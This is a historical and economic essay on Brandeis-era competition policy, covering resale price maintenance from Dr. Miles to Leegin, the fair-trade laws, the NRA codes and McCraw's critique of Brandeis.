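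Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dissented. He pointed out that the company could lawfully have made each druggist its agent, kept ownership of the bottles until a customer bought them, and set the price that way. He added that people could do without Dr. Miles's medicines. Holmes thought the company knew better than judges which price would bring it the most business.

Blair and Haynes (2010), in *Leegin, The Political Backlash*, call it an error to treat a restraint between a maker and its shops like one among competitors. They have a point, because dealers in a cartel want a wide margin, while a maker usually wants its shops to take a narrow one. The maker earns the same on each bottle and sells more bottles when the retail price is lower. But anyone defending fixed retail prices then has to answer Hughes's question of why a company would set a high one, giving up sales to enrich its dealers.

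### A dollar watch for 67 cents

Brandeis argued in Harper's Weekly that price cutting would lead shops to stop selling the maker's product. He didn't give a wholesale price for the Ingersoll watch, so suppose it was 70 cents. Ten jewellers in a town each sell ten watches a month for a dollar and keep 30 cents on each. Then a department store advertises the watch for 67 cents. It sells 300 in a month and loses 3 cents on each, or $9 in all. Brandeis called the cheap watch a "mis-leader" because he thought the store's real purpose was to make customers believe its suits and gold rings were equally good bargains. If 30 of the 300 customers also buy a ring that earns the store $2, it makes $60 on the rings.

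The jewellers can't match 67 cents without losing money. If they keep charging a dollar, their customers will think they have always overcharged, so some jewellers stop selling the watch. The department store soon moves on to another bargain, and the maker has fewer shops selling its watch.

| | Watches sold in the month of the sale | Watches sold in each later month | Total for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
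| No price cut | 100 | 100 | 1,200 |
| Price cut, all jewellers take the watch back | 300 | 100 | 1,400 |
| Price cut, half the jewellers drop it for good | 300 | 50 | 850 |

The maker gets 70 cents a watch in every case, so the sale helps the maker if the jewellers come back and hurts it if later sales fall below 82 a month. Brandeis was sure that a single prominent price-cutter could ruin a market, but he didn't report how many shops had dropped the Ingersoll or any other brand.

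His remedy also went further than the problem required. Suppose a cheaply run shop can cover its costs with a margin of 15 cents and sells the watch for 85 cents. It isn't losing money or misleading anyone, but a fixed price of a dollar would ban its discount as well as the department store's. A law against selling below wholesale cost would ban only the department store's discount. Brandeis supported laws against cut-throat pricing, but he didn't explain why they would not be enough here.

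Brandeis answered the comparison with a dealers' cartel by saying that "no man is bound to compete with himself". A maker could lawfully choose to supply only one shop in each town, which would leave no competition among dealers in its brand. He saw no reason to forbid it to supply ten shops and set one retail price for them all, as long as its brand still had to compete with others.

When only a few makers in a trade fix their retail prices, the practice is clearly different from rivals agreeing on a price. The difference matters less when most makers do it, because every shop must then take the fixed margin on nearly everything it sells. Customers then can't find a cheaper shop, even though no makers have agreed on anything with each other. California's druggists wanted something close to this.

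### The druggists' campaign

According to Jotwell, a journal of legal book reviews, Brandeis coined the term "fair trade" for resale price maintenance, and manufacturers and dealers founded the American Fair Trade League in response to *Dr. Miles*. Shopkeepers as well as manufacturers supported the Stevens bill, on which Brandeis testified in January 1915. The Congressional Record (1914) lists a supporting petition from Wisconsin's retail jewellers, the kind of shop Brandeis had in mind. Neither the Stevens bill nor its successors in the 1920s became law.

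The campaign succeeded first in California. Sawyer, in *California Fair Trade*, credits much of this to Edna Gleason, a pharmacist who owned three drugstores in Stockton. Her main target was discount shops known as "pineboards", which rented cheap premises, employed no pharmacists, and sold branded goods for less than even the chain stores did. Many chains joined her movement. When a pineboard opened in Stockton in 1927, local merchants set up a discount drugstore of their own, and Gleason bought out the newcomer by October. She and a colleague then surveyed more than 1,200 druggists about prices and competition and presented the results to the state legislature.

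California's Fair Trade Act of 1931 let manufacturers enforce retail price contracts on branded goods that faced open competition from similar products. The competition requirement matched Brandeis's distinction. The Dr. Miles company opened a California branch, sent out more than 4,000 contracts, and sued two cut-rate drugstore companies, which settled.

In 1933 California's legislature added what was later called the nonsigner clause. Once a maker had a price contract with one shop, the price bound other shops too, even if they had refused to sign. Anyone harmed by a price cut could sue, including a rival druggist. Most other states passed similar laws during the 1930s, and some copied California's text, including a typing error.

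The clause broke with Brandeis's case. He had defended contracts that shops were free to refuse, and had quoted an English judge on the sanctity of agreements that people enter "freely and voluntarily". The campaign also looked more and more like the dealers' combination that Hughes had described, since manufacturers often fixed prices because druggists wanted them to. Sawyer reports that pharmacists pressed manufacturers to write and enforce the contracts, watched one another's prices, and reported anyone who undercut them.

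### From Old Dearborn to repeal

*Old Dearborn* (1936) was the first test of these laws in the U.S. Supreme Court. A Chicago liquor dealer who had not signed a contract cut the price of Seagram whiskies. The Court upheld Illinois's nonsigner clause because the dealer owned the bottles but not the brand's reputation. He could still remove the labels and charge what he liked. Brandeis joined the decision, and no justice dissented. His vote is weak evidence that he liked the clause, since he usually let states experiment with economic laws he might not have chosen.

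State laws could not protect contracts in interstate trade from the Sherman Act. EBSCO's *Miller-Tydings Act Legalizes Retail Price Maintenance* names the League and the National Association of Retail Druggists among the groups that sought legislation. In 1937 Congress passed the Miller-Tydings Act, which exempted resale price contracts where state law allowed them. The exemption did not cover agreements among makers or among shops, so Congress adopted Brandeis's distinction too.

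In *Schwegmann* (1951), the Court ruled that Miller-Tydings protected only contracts, so a New Orleans supermarket that had refused to sign one could sell whisky below the fixed price. Within about a week, Macy's in New York cut the prices of thousands of branded items, and its rivals followed. The price war gives some support to both sides. Large stores were evidently willing to sell for much less than the fixed prices, but some sold below wholesale cost to draw in customers, as Brandeis had warned.

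Congress restored the nonsigner clauses with the McGuire Act of 1952, but state courts then struck down many of them. They were fully in force in only fourteen states by early 1975, when Ash, the federal budget director, proposed repeal. The White House's *Notice to the Press* (1975) said that fair-trade laws had raised the prices of televisions, large appliances, drugs, books, clothing and other goods. The Department of Commerce (1975) said more cautiously that repeal could stimulate competition and reduce prices.

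In *Statement on the Consumer Goods Pricing Act of 1975*, President Gerald Ford (1975) described the laws as a response to the Depression and said that 46 states had passed them over the years. He signed the repeal, U.S. Congress' *Consumer Goods Pricing Act of 1975* (1975), in December 1975. It took effect ninety days later, and *Dr. Miles* governed the practice again.

### Why a maker might want a higher retail price

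Economists have offered two main kinds of explanation for why a maker would accept lower sales to give its dealers a wider margin. In the first, the maker is paying for something the dealers do. Suppose a maker sells sewing machines to shops for $60. A discounter adds $8 and charges $68. Another shop spends $12 more on a lesson for each buyer and charges $80. Customers take the lesson at that shop but buy from the discounter, so the shop stops giving lessons, and 100 people a year buy a machine. If the maker fixes the price at $80, the discounter can no longer undercut the shop, the lessons return, and 130 people a year buy a machine despite the higher price.

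The other explanation is a cartel, among either shops or makers. Druggists who want to fix prices may get makers to do it for them, because a maker can cut off any shop that cheats. Fixed retail prices may also help makers maintain a cartel of their own. If a shop can't pass a secret discount on to its customers, the discount wins the maker few extra sales, so makers have less reason to cheat. Gundlach, Manning and Cannon (2014), in *Resale Price Maintenance*, add that a large maker can offer shops a generous guaranteed margin on condition that they refuse rival brands. The rivals it shuts out may be the small manufacturers Brandeis wanted to protect.

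Sales figures are the usual way to tell these explanations apart. If the fixed price pays for useful service, sales should stay level or rise, while a cartel should reduce them. But a rise in sales doesn't prove that buyers gain. In the sewing machine example, suppose the first 100 buyers already know how to sew. They pay $12 more for a lesson they don't need, or $1,200 in all. If the 30 new buyers each value the machine and lesson at $10 more than the price, they gain $300, so buyers as a group lose $900 even though the maker is better off.

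Gundlach and colleagues found eleven case studies of whether fixed prices encouraged dealers to promote a product, and eight found evidence that they did. Coors distributors, for example, took better care of their beer's quality before it was sold. A study of Sealy found no such effect on service. Evidence of collusion is also mixed. Studies of General Electric and also of Coors suggested that manufacturers had formed cartels, but studies of Corning Glass and the California wine industry found no collusion. In the largest study, Ippolito examined 206 lawsuits from 1976 to 1982. About 65 percent referred to dealers exploiting one another's services or to related explanations, and only 13 percent alleged a cartel. The 13 percent figure may understate collusion, because fixed retail prices were illegal per se in those years and a plaintiff didn't need to prove a cartel to win.

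### *Leegin*

These arguments helped persuade five of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices to overrule *Dr. Miles* in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin made Brighton belts and handbags, and its owner, Jerry Kohl, had once run a small shop. According to Baker, Kohl preferred to sell through small independent shops and wanted them to have enough margin to promote his products. He also didn't want customers to hesitate to buy a bag for fear of seeing it on sale elsewhere the next week. Brandeis had described a very similar manufacturer in 1913.

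But Kay's Kloset, the shop that Leegin cut off, was also small. The clothing shop, in a Dallas suburb, had been selling Brighton products at 20 percent off, and its owners said they were trying to compete with nearby stores. A fixed price protects small shops that want to charge more, but it harms small shops that want to discount, and Brandeis's article doesn't mention this second group.

Klein (2021) points out that makers often cut off discounters that provide much the same service as other shops, and that this seems to have happened to Kay's Kloset. If so, the simple story about free lessons doesn't explain Leegin's policy. Other versions of the theory might, such as the idea that a respected shop assures customers of a brand's quality just by stocking it, and needs a good margin to keep doing so. A study of Florsheim shoes supports this version, but one of Levi Strauss found only weak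 evidence for it.

Since *Leegin*, federal courts have judged minimum retail prices under the rule of reason. The *Leegin* majority thought courts should be more suspicious if many competing makers fixed prices, if shops had demanded the policy, or if a dominant maker or shop was behind it. The druggists' campaign of the 1930s would have raised the first two concerns. In *Bye Bye Bargain?*, Brunell (2009) told a House subcommittee that Congress had long endorsed the strict rule the Court had abandoned. At least nine states have kept that rule under their own laws.

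### What buyers paid

Before 1975, researchers could compare the price of the same product in states with and without fair-trade laws. Gundlach and colleagues found 54 empirical studies of resale price maintenance going back to 1929. Almost a third made this kind of comparison, and most of those found higher prices where the laws were in force. Later studies of France, Germany and the United States after *Leegin* also found higher prices.

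The Justice Department estimated for Congress in 1975 that fixed prices had raised what buyers paid by 19 to 27 percent. On that estimate, a watch with a fixed price of a dollar would otherwise have sold for 79 to 84 cents. The estimate is plausible for goods that large stores wanted to discount, but comparing states doesn't show how much of the difference paid for service that buyers valued.

In his *Leegin* dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer used the same range to estimate what the practice might cost if it returned. The American Antitrust Institute (2007), which opposed the decision, cites his figure of $750 to $1,000 a year for a family of four. If makers fixed the prices of $300 billion of goods a year, and those prices rose by 19 to 27 percent, Americans would pay $57 billion to $81 billion more. That is about $760 to $1,080 for every four people in a population of 300 million. But the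 $300 billion was an assumption, about a tenth of the sales that might be affected, and nobody knew how many makers would fix their prices.

Alexander MacKay and David Smith, then doctoral students at the University of Chicago, looked for the effect in shop data. They measured how prices and quantities changed in 1,083 narrow product categories, such as frozen broccoli, between the first half of 2007, just before the decision, and the second half of 2009. They then compared the changes in states that followed *Leegin* with those in states that kept the strict rule. Prices rose significantly more in the *Leegin* states in 15 percent of categories, and significantly more in the strict states in 6.9 percent. Quantities fell in the *Leegin* states relative to the strict ones in 14.7 percent of categories and rose in 3 percent. MacKay and Smith concluded that the lenient rule probably did consumers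 more harm than good.

*Why the New Evidence on Minimum RPM Doesn’t Justify a Per Se* (Lambert 2013) argues that the study doesn't support this conclusion. MacKay and Smith had no evidence that any maker in these categories had fixed a retail price. Only 17 categories, or 1.6 percent, showed both the higher price and the lower quantity that a harmful restraint should produce. The data also covered only about 30 percent of household spending, mostly groceries and small items that need no demonstration.

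The most damaging point is that only 17 of the 1,083 categories showed both a price rise and a fall in quantity. If the two changes had been independent, about 24 would have shown both. Price rises and quantity falls therefore happened mostly to different products, and something other than fixed retail prices probably caused many of them. The recession of 2008 and 2009, for example, was worse in some states than in others. But the method could also miss real harm. A maker that sets one price for the whole country would raise it in strict and lenient states alike, so comparing those states would not reveal the increase.

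The older comparisons are better evidence on price because they covered goods whose makers were known to be fixing prices. Buyers therefore probably paid more under fair trade, though the range of 19 to 27 percent is too uncertain to apply to every product.

### Whether small shops gained

The little evidence available suggests that higher prices were not very effective at keeping small shops open, a benefit that might have made them worth paying. Bicks (1959), a senior official in the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, told a House committee that higher fair-trade prices would not benefit small business. In 1975 a Senate committee reported that business failures were 55 percent more frequent in states with fair-trade laws than in states without them, and that between 1956 and 1972 the number of small shops grew 32 percent faster in the states without the laws.

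These figures count against the druggists' claim, but they don't show that the laws caused shops to fail. Texas never had a fair-trade law, and its population was growing fast, so new shops would probably have opened there anyway. States where small shops were already in trouble may have been more reluctant to give up their laws. The businesses counted as "small shops" also included many, such as restaurants and grocers, that sold few or no goods at fixed prices.

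There are also good reasons to doubt that fixed prices help small shops for long. A guaranteed margin attracts new shops. If the ten jewellers together sell 100 watches a month and earn 30 cents on each watch, each jeweller makes $3 a month from the brand. If five more jewellers open, each makes only $2, although buyers still pay a dollar. A chain store with lower costs earns the same 30 cents per watch but keeps more of it as profit, which it can spend on opening another branch. This may be why so many chains supported the druggists. Large stores could also avoid fixed prices by selling their own brands, as Macy's did, which most small shops could not do.

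Fair trade probably helped some druggists in the 1930s, when prices were falling and cut-rate pineboard drugstores were new. Nobody has shown that it kept more small shops open over several decades. Buyers most likely paid for the laws through higher prices, and much of that money went to larger shops.

States lost their nonsigner clauses at different times, which would allow a better test. Researchers could use retail censuses to count independent drugstores, chain drugstores and independent grocers in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Druggists sold many goods at fixed prices and grocers sold few. If fair trade protected small shops, independent drugstores should have closed faster than independent grocers once a state lost its clause, and faster than drugstores across the border where the clause remained. If they closed at the same rate while the prices of branded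 medicines fell, buyers had been paying more without saving the shops.

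## Whether government sponsorship keeps industry cooperation honest

Brandeis expected a public body to oversee cooperating firms, and the federal government tried several ways of doing so between 1917 and 1935. It negotiated prices with whole industries during the First World War, helped trade associations draft rules in the 1920s, and gave such rules the force of law in 1933. Cooperation stayed most honest when the government sponsor could neither force outsiders to join nor protect members from prosecution.

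### The War Industries Board

The United States set up the War Industries Board in July 1917, three months after entering the war, to coordinate military purchases and organize production. Kirat and Marty explain that the board at first had no legal power to impose prices, so it worked through trade associations and influential businessmen. It usually set one price for an industry, high enough to cover production costs and a reasonable profit. If that price was $60 a ton, a mill with costs of $55 a ton earned $5 and one with costs of $40 earned $20, so both had a reason to cut costs.

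The purpose was to hold prices down, and the government, as a major customer, had a strong incentive to do so. Winerman and Kovacic write in *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency* that the war virtually suspended antitrust enforcement and diverted the young FTC from its intended work.

When the fighting stopped, businesses expected prices to collapse and wanted a similar system to keep them up. President Wilson refused to extend the wartime board's mandate in November 1918, and in December he refused a plan, backed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers, to exempt price-stabilizing agreements from antitrust law. William Redfield, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted to help industry and tried again in 1919 with an Industrial Board that would approve agreed prices. It was the Railroad Administration, which was then running the railroads and bought a great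 deal of steel, that saw the board as a way for steelmakers to charge more. The Treasury Secretary also objected, and Wilson rejected the proposals.

### Trade practice conferences

The FTC's early leaders were closer to Brandeis. Edward Hurley, a former tool manufacturer who became chairman in 1916, started a campaign to teach firms cost accounting. He described companies that made six products, lost money on three of them, and believed that those three helped to pay the overheads. One of the three might be the only product of a small competitor, who could not survive against a price below cost. Hurley thought that proper accounts would expose the problem and make a remedy possible. (A company that wanted to ruin the competitor could, of course, use the same accounts to see what it would cost.)

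The commission also held trade practice conferences. An industry, usually through its trade association, asked for one, and the commission invited the firms in the trade. A commissioner presided while the firms discussed practices they objected to, such as bribing a customer's buyers or mislabelling goods, and voted on rules. The commission then reviewed the rules and sorted them into two groups. Group I rules covered practices the commission already considered illegal, so it could bring a complaint against any firm that broke one, even a firm that had voted against it. Group II rules covered practices the trade wanted to encourage, such as keeping uniform accounts. The commission accepted these rules as the industry's own opinion, and following them was essentially voluntary.

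This procedure is close to what Brandeis wanted, but a rule about honest dealing can also discourage price cuts, as the sugar refiners' rules did.

The courts kept the commission's powers narrow. In *FTC v. Gratz* (1920), the Supreme Court held that judges should define unfair competition. Brandeis dissented because he thought the ruling could defeat the purpose of the FTC Act. According to Mehrotra, Berk argues that such defeats left the commission room to experiment with conferences and other voluntary methods. Kirat and Marty date the revival of the conferences to 1928, but the Federal Trade Commission (1926) had already included an appendix of conference statements in its annual report. The Federal Trade Commission (1928) included a section on a special conference division in its report and listed at least a dozen industries, including motion pictures, golf balls, furs and hickory handles.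 The Federal Trade Commission (1929) opened its next report with a section called "The Commission as an Aid to Business".

The Justice Department was uneasy about rules that touched on prices, and around 1930 the FTC rewrote or withdrew many that it had accepted. Official encouragement had already given little protection to the makers of bolts, nuts and rivets. They had disbanded their price-reporting association after the hardwood ruling of 1921 and re-formed it in 1925 to discuss costs instead of prices. A national conference on distribution presented it as a model in 1928. The FTC began formal proceedings against it in September 1929, and the Justice Department then took it to court. The members replied that they exchanged no prices, punished nobody, and still charged different amounts. They closed the association under a consent decree in March 1931, so no court decided whether discussing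 costs had raised prices.

### Hoover at the Commerce Department

Herbert Hoover, Secretary of Commerce from 1921 to 1928, wanted government to help trade associations without commanding them, a policy historians call associationalism. He thought an association could serve interests beyond its members' own, for example by reducing waste, as long as membership was voluntary and open and the government did not punish firms for ignoring the association's agreements.

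After the hardwood ruling, Hoover had his department distribute industry statistics itself. This partly solved the problem of sellers seeing figures that buyers didn't, because both could read a government publication. In 1923 a federal court in Ohio accepted a tile makers' association that collected information but passed it to the government instead of circulating it among its members.

Hoover also wanted legal protection for trade associations. He repeatedly but unsuccessfully asked Attorney General Harry Daugherty to approve their activities. In 1922 he worked with the FTC's chairman and a senator on a bill to give them antitrust immunity, but the bill failed. He had more success with Daugherty's successor, Harlan Stone, a friend who sympathized with the associations. As attorney general, Stone helped prepare the government's case against the flooring makers. He then joined the Supreme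 Court, did not recuse himself from the case, and wrote the opinion that cleared them.

But Hoover would not accept compulsion. In 1931 Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed forcing medium and large firms to join trade associations, which would stabilize prices under FTC supervision. Hoover, by then president, called this "the most gigantic proposal of monopoly ever made in history".

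### The printers' worksheets

Commercial printing is the best case for the kind of association Brandeis had in mind. The sociologist Marc Schneiberg and the political scientist Gerald Berk describe it in *From Categorical Imperative to Learning by Categories* (2010). When printers met in New York in 1909, the panic of 1907 had made competition fierce, their typesetters had won an eight-hour day, and attempts to fix prices had failed. Some blamed what one printer later called the "volume bug", in which a printer would buy a press because his competitor had one and then take any job at any price to keep it running.

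The printers' association, the United Typothetae of America, offered members a monthly worksheet, Form 9-H, with a column for each department, such as hand typesetting, small presses or the bindery, and a row for each cost, such as wages, rent or depreciation. A printer could add his own columns, for example to compare two presses. On a second form, he could trace each order through the departments to see which jobs made money. From 1915 the association published industry-wide average costs for each department.

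One printer reported discovering that he was losing more than $300 a year on ink alone. Another reported that some hand-operated machines produced more when they ran more slowly. Other industries copied the idea, often after asking members to work out the cost of an identical product. The estimates differed by as much as 139 percent in printing and 250 percent in drugs, mainly because firms kept their books differently.

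These examples show that firms could learn from one another without agreeing on a price, but they don't show how often this happened, because most come from speeches and articles by people promoting the system. Berk and Schneiberg (2005), in *Varieties in Capitalism, Varieties of Association*, studied the spread and effects of such associations across 344 industries and concluded that the effort was "remarkably successful". But firms that adopted careful accounting may have been better managed already, so someone comparing industries can easily credit the association with what good managers would have done anyway.

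The scale was also modest. Schneiberg and Berk count 246 associations, in about 30 percent of manufacturing industries, that had at least shown interest by 1925. Only 13 percent of industries had put some version of the system into practice, and 6 percent had a complete one. According to the publisher's summary of Berk (2009), 30 percent of manufacturing industries used regulated competition to improve their performance, but that figure appears to include industries whose associations had done little more than join discussions.

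Some reformers wanted to use the cost figures to set prices. Charles Stevenson, an accountant who worked for the envelope makers' association, proposed basing prices on an industry's average cost. He expected efficient firms to earn extra profits and inefficient ones to improve or close, which would gradually bring the average down. Suppose three firms can make a box of envelopes for $8, $10 and $12, and all charge the average of $10 plus $1. If they competed, the lowest-cost firm might charge $9 and win most of the orders. Under Stevenson's plan, it charges $11 and keeps the extra $2. If it then cuts its cost to $5, the average falls to $9 and the price to $10, so buyers get $1 of the $3 saving. If the industry had a hundred firms, the same cut would lower the price by 3 cents.

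Whether Form 9-H helped competition therefore depended on what printers did after filling it in. A speaker at one of their conventions predicted that printers who knew their costs would lose business but make more profit, because they would refuse unprofitable jobs or raise their prices. That could be an improvement, since a firm that unknowingly sells below cost may not last, but customers could also end up paying more. The best way to find out would be to compare prices for standard jobs, such as a thousand business cards, between cities where most printers had adopted the system and cities where few had. Records of how many small printers failed in each city would show whether the accounts helped them survive.

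The historian Robert Himmelberg interprets the period very differently in *The Origins of the National Recovery Administration* (1976). He argues that business leaders had wanted weaker antitrust laws since 1918 and kept pressing for them until they succeeded in 1933. Berk and Himmelberg can both be right, because Berk looks at what some associations did for their members, while Himmelberg looks at what business groups asked of the government. Printers didn't need an antitrust exemption to compare the cost of running a bindery, so an industry that spent fifteen years asking for one probably wanted to do more than compare costs.

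### The codes of 1933

Franklin Roosevelt blamed the Depression partly on excessive competition, which he thought had driven down prices and wages. The National Industrial Recovery Act of June 1933 tried to correct this by having each industry adopt a "code of fair competition". According to Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024), the act was meant to contain destructive competition and selling below cost, which had also worried Brandeis before the First World War.

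Cole and Ohanian (2004), in *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, describe how firms and workers negotiated the codes under the guidance of a new agency, the National Recovery Administration (NRA). The president approved a code only if the industry raised wages and accepted collective bargaining with an independent union. In return, the Act suspended the antitrust laws. Each code bound every firm in its industry. By 1934, codes covered more than 500 industries, which accounted for nearly 80 percent of private employment outside farming.

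Most codes restricted competition, and a minimum price was the most common restriction. Some codes also limited production or investment in new plant. Many set up open-price systems in which a firm, unlike the members of Eddy's associations, had to announce a price cut in advance and then wait. The wait gave its rivals time to talk it out of the cut.

Kirat and Marty report that, in practice, trade associations controlled the system and large firms gained most from it. The NRA could not properly oversee some 600 codes, so it left most enforcement to private "code authorities". Small firms had good reason to complain about minimum prices. A little-known manufacturer might win customers by charging $9 for something a famous brand sold for $10, and a $10 minimum price took away its main advantage. Brandeis had defended fixed prices only when a manufacturer set them for his own product.

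Protests from businesses, consumers and government purchasing agencies led Roosevelt to appoint a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow. The board studied 26 codes and found monopolistic practices in all 16 of the covered industries that Cole and Ohanian classify as cartelized. It also found that one covered service, cleaning and dyeing, remained very competitive, so a code did not always produce a working cartel.

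Many firms soon stopped obeying the codes anyway. *An Anatomy of a Cartel* attributes the 1934 collapse in compliance to a change in firms' expectations. At first they thought violators would lose the Blue Eagle, the emblem of firms that complied, and that customers would then boycott them. Once they saw punishment was unlikely, they went back to cutting prices.

### *Schechter* and Brandeis

The Supreme Court ended the experiment on May 27, 1935, in *Schechter*, a case about a Brooklyn poultry business convicted of breaking the live poultry code. The justices held unanimously that Congress had given away too much of its lawmaking power and that the code regulated local trade beyond Congress's reach. Chief Justice Hughes contrasted the codes with the procedure of the FTC, which had to file a complaint, hold a hearing and base any order on evidence that a court could review.

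Brandeis joined the *Schechter* opinion. Thomas Corcoran, one of Roosevelt's aides, recalled that Brandeis told him afterwards to warn the president that the Court would not let the government centralize everything. Kirat and Marty find his vote consistent with his earlier views, because the NRA used government power to coerce firms, mainly for the benefit of large ones. This is plausible and fits both his dissent in the hardwood case and his fear of regulatory capture. But the Court decided the case on constitutional grounds, and Brandeis wrote no opinion of his own, so we can't infer from his vote how he would have judged a voluntary code.

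His friend Felix Frankfurter saw more continuity, describing the NRA as simply formalizing the kinds of cooperation the Court had allowed in 1925. That understates the change, since the flooring makers in that case could set their own prices and could not make anyone else join.

### What happened to prices

The simplest comparison is between soft coal, which had a code, and hard coal, whose industry and miners failed to agree on one. Cole and Ohanian find that, relative to their long-term trend, soft-coal wages rose by about 22 percent between 1933 and 1934, while hard-coal wages fell by 7 percent. From February 1933 to May 1935, the price of soft coal rose by 17 percent relative to the price of consumer services, and the price of hard coal fell by 19 percent. The code probably explains much of this difference, but it may not explain all of it, because hard coal mostly heated homes, where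 it was losing customers to other fuels, whereas soft coal also supplied factories, which were recovering.

In the industries for which Cole and Ohanian have figures, excluding rubber, relative prices were on average 20 percent higher in June 1934 than in February 1933. The codes can't have caused the whole increase. Textile prices were already up 32 percent in April 1933, two months before the Act passed, and the fall of the dollar that spring raised the prices of many traded goods. Car prices rose by only 3 percent by June 1934, and chemical prices fell by 2 percent.

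Cole and Ohanian's best-known result comes from a mathematical model of the economy in which firms in some industries may collude if they reach a wage agreement with their workers. They compared the model's results with those of a competitive version and with the actual economy from 1934 to 1939. They concluded that New Deal policies accounted for about 60 percent of the gap between output and its long-term trend. Output per adult was still 27 percent below trend in 1939, so the policies would account for about 16 of those percentage points. But this estimate includes the effects of the stronger union rights Congress created in 1935 and the weak antitrust enforcement of the following years, so it doesn't show what the codes did on their own, much less what agreements between firms would have done without the wage increases.

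Studies of individual factories give a clearer view of how firms behaved. Vickers and Ziebarth (2014), in *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?*, used census records of macaroni plants. The margin between price and cost did not change after the Act, which seems to count against collusion. But prices became more alike, changed less over time, and responded less to changes in cost. Better information could make prices more alike, as Brandeis expected, because firms would learn what others were charging. It doesn't explain why a plant would adjust its price less when its costs changed. Collusion is the better explanation, though apparently it was not profitable enough to widen margins.

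Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, studied cement plants in 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Cement is expensive to ship, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Before the Act, a plant's price tended to be higher when its nearest neighbour's costs were higher, as one would expect if the two were competing. Under the code, this connection disappeared. The result gives some support to Brandeis's vote in 1925 to let cement makers in the eastern states exchange information. If cement plants were still competing several years later, the code probably stopped them, not the exchange of information.

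The codes may also have taught firms to collude. Alexander (1994) used census data to estimate how concentrated an industry had to be before collusion was worthwhile. The study found a threshold of 60 percent in 1933, none in 1935, and only 38 percent in 1937. This suggests that some less concentrated industries could still collude after the codes ended.

Steel companies evidently coordinated their prices. Between June 1935 and May 1936, Interior Secretary Harold Ickes received identical bids from them on 257 occasions, at prices 50 percent above those of foreign steel. Ickes ordered from Germany instead, but Roosevelt cancelled the contract under pressure from the steel trade association and the steelworkers' union. Roosevelt changed course in 1938 and put Thurman Arnold in charge of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. Many of Arnold's cases concerned agreements that firms had made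 between 1933 and 1935 and submitted to the National Recovery Administration.

### Sponsors, prosecutors and customers

On paper, the NRA met Brandeis's condition of public supervision more fully than any trade association of the 1920s had. It failed his other conditions because it bound firms that objected and let the largest firms write the rules. Supervision made both faults worse, because the government's authority now backed whatever the dominant firms had agreed.

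The printers' association had much less power. It could offer members a worksheet and a table of averages, but printers could ignore them and charge whatever they liked, so the association had to be useful to its members. The threat of prosecution also helped limit such associations to work on costs and methods. The FTC could encourage the bolt makers, but it could not stop the Justice Department from suing them, whereas the NRA's approval protected firms from the antitrust laws. A sponsor is likely to see its industry's point of view, so it matters that another agency can disagree.

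Customers could also restrain industry cooperation. The Railroad Administration helped stop the postwar price scheme because it was a large buyer with influence inside the government. Ickes was in a similar position in 1936, but the president overruled him. Ordinary buyers of bread or clothing had much less influence over the codes.

It is harder to say which parts of the codes weakened competition. Some codes set minimum prices or waiting periods, while others mainly regulated wages and hours. Researchers could use the 1933 and 1935 census records to compare plants under the two kinds, allowing for the wage increases each code required. If prices stopped following costs only where there was a price floor or a waiting period, the government could have sponsored other kinds of cooperation with much less risk. If the same thing happened under codes with no price provisions, then bringing firms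 together under official protection was enough to weaken competition.

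## Whether protecting small business served the public

The fair-trade laws and the codes of 1933 both protected sellers by making buyers pay more. The business historian Thomas McCraw thought that Brandeis's ideas led naturally to such laws. In *Prophets of Regulation* (1984), McCraw argued that Brandeis had misunderstood why big companies existed and had served shopkeepers at their customers' expense. Other historians have defended Brandeis, though some defend his politics more than his economics.

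### McCraw's critique

McCraw divided the economy into "center" industries, where big firms work well, and "peripheral" industries, where they don't. His *Louis D. Brandeis Reappraised* (1985) lists steel, oil and cars as industries where bigness is inevitable, and leather, clothing and food service as ones where it is a curse.

Much of the difference comes from the cost of equipment. Suppose a steel mill costs $1 million a year to own, however much it makes. That comes to $100 a ton at 10,000 tons a year but only $10 a ton at 100,000, so a small producer can't compete. A shoe company might need one machine per worker, which costs $100 a year and makes 1,000 pairs. The machine costs 10 cents a pair whether the company has ten workers or a thousand, and the larger company also has to pay managers. Center firms have another reason to grow, since an expensive plant loses money when it stands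 idle, and they often buy their suppliers and distributors to keep it running.

McCraw noted that large firms are found in much the same industries in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. The unfair tactics of American trusts are therefore unlikely to be the main reason those industries have large firms. He added that officials who tried to make naturally large businesses small had little success.

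McCraw went too far in claiming that the diversity of industries "eluded" Brandeis, because Brandeis had written in *Trusts and Efficiency* that the most efficient size differed from one line of business to another. Brandeis's mistake was to expect that size to be modest almost everywhere, because he thought it was limited by one person's capacity to manage. John and Smith report in *Beyond the New Deal* that McCraw drew on unpublished lectures Brandeis wrote in the 1890s for a business law course. McCraw found that Brandeis, in these lectures, confused firms that absorb competitors with firms that absorb suppliers and distributors. But the lectures are weak evidence of what Brandeis thought by 1912, after he had studied the government's reports on steel, oil and tobacco.

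McCraw also thought Brandeis had adopted the interests of his clients, who were mostly small and medium-sized manufacturers of shoes and paper, along with some Boston merchants. He called Brandeis "the small businessman's lawyer", who had to defend high prices to defend small firms. ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank, claims more harshly that Brandeis used "freedom" to mean protecting small-town merchants and bankers from competition. His clients may explain his views, but that doesn't make the views wrong.

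According to American Heritage's *Men Who Made the Rules*, McCraw described Brandeis as wanting small retailers to be free to fix prices "in concert with each other". That misstates Brandeis's 1913 proposal, which was to let an individual manufacturer set the retail price of its own product, but it fairly describes what the druggists later turned his campaign into.

### Three replies

The economic historian Gavin Wright questioned the division between center and peripheral firms. As John and Smith recount, he found no rigorous research showing why large, integrated companies survived, and he cited Lamoreaux's work on the merger movement, which cast doubt on the economic case for many of the mergers. Wright also pointed out that the supposedly natural structure of big companies had settled down only in the 1920s and was changing again by the 1960s. McCraw himself conceded that the division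 became less useful after the Second World War. Chain stores are also hard to classify as center or peripheral, because grocery chains grew enormous without needing anything as expensive as a blast furnace.

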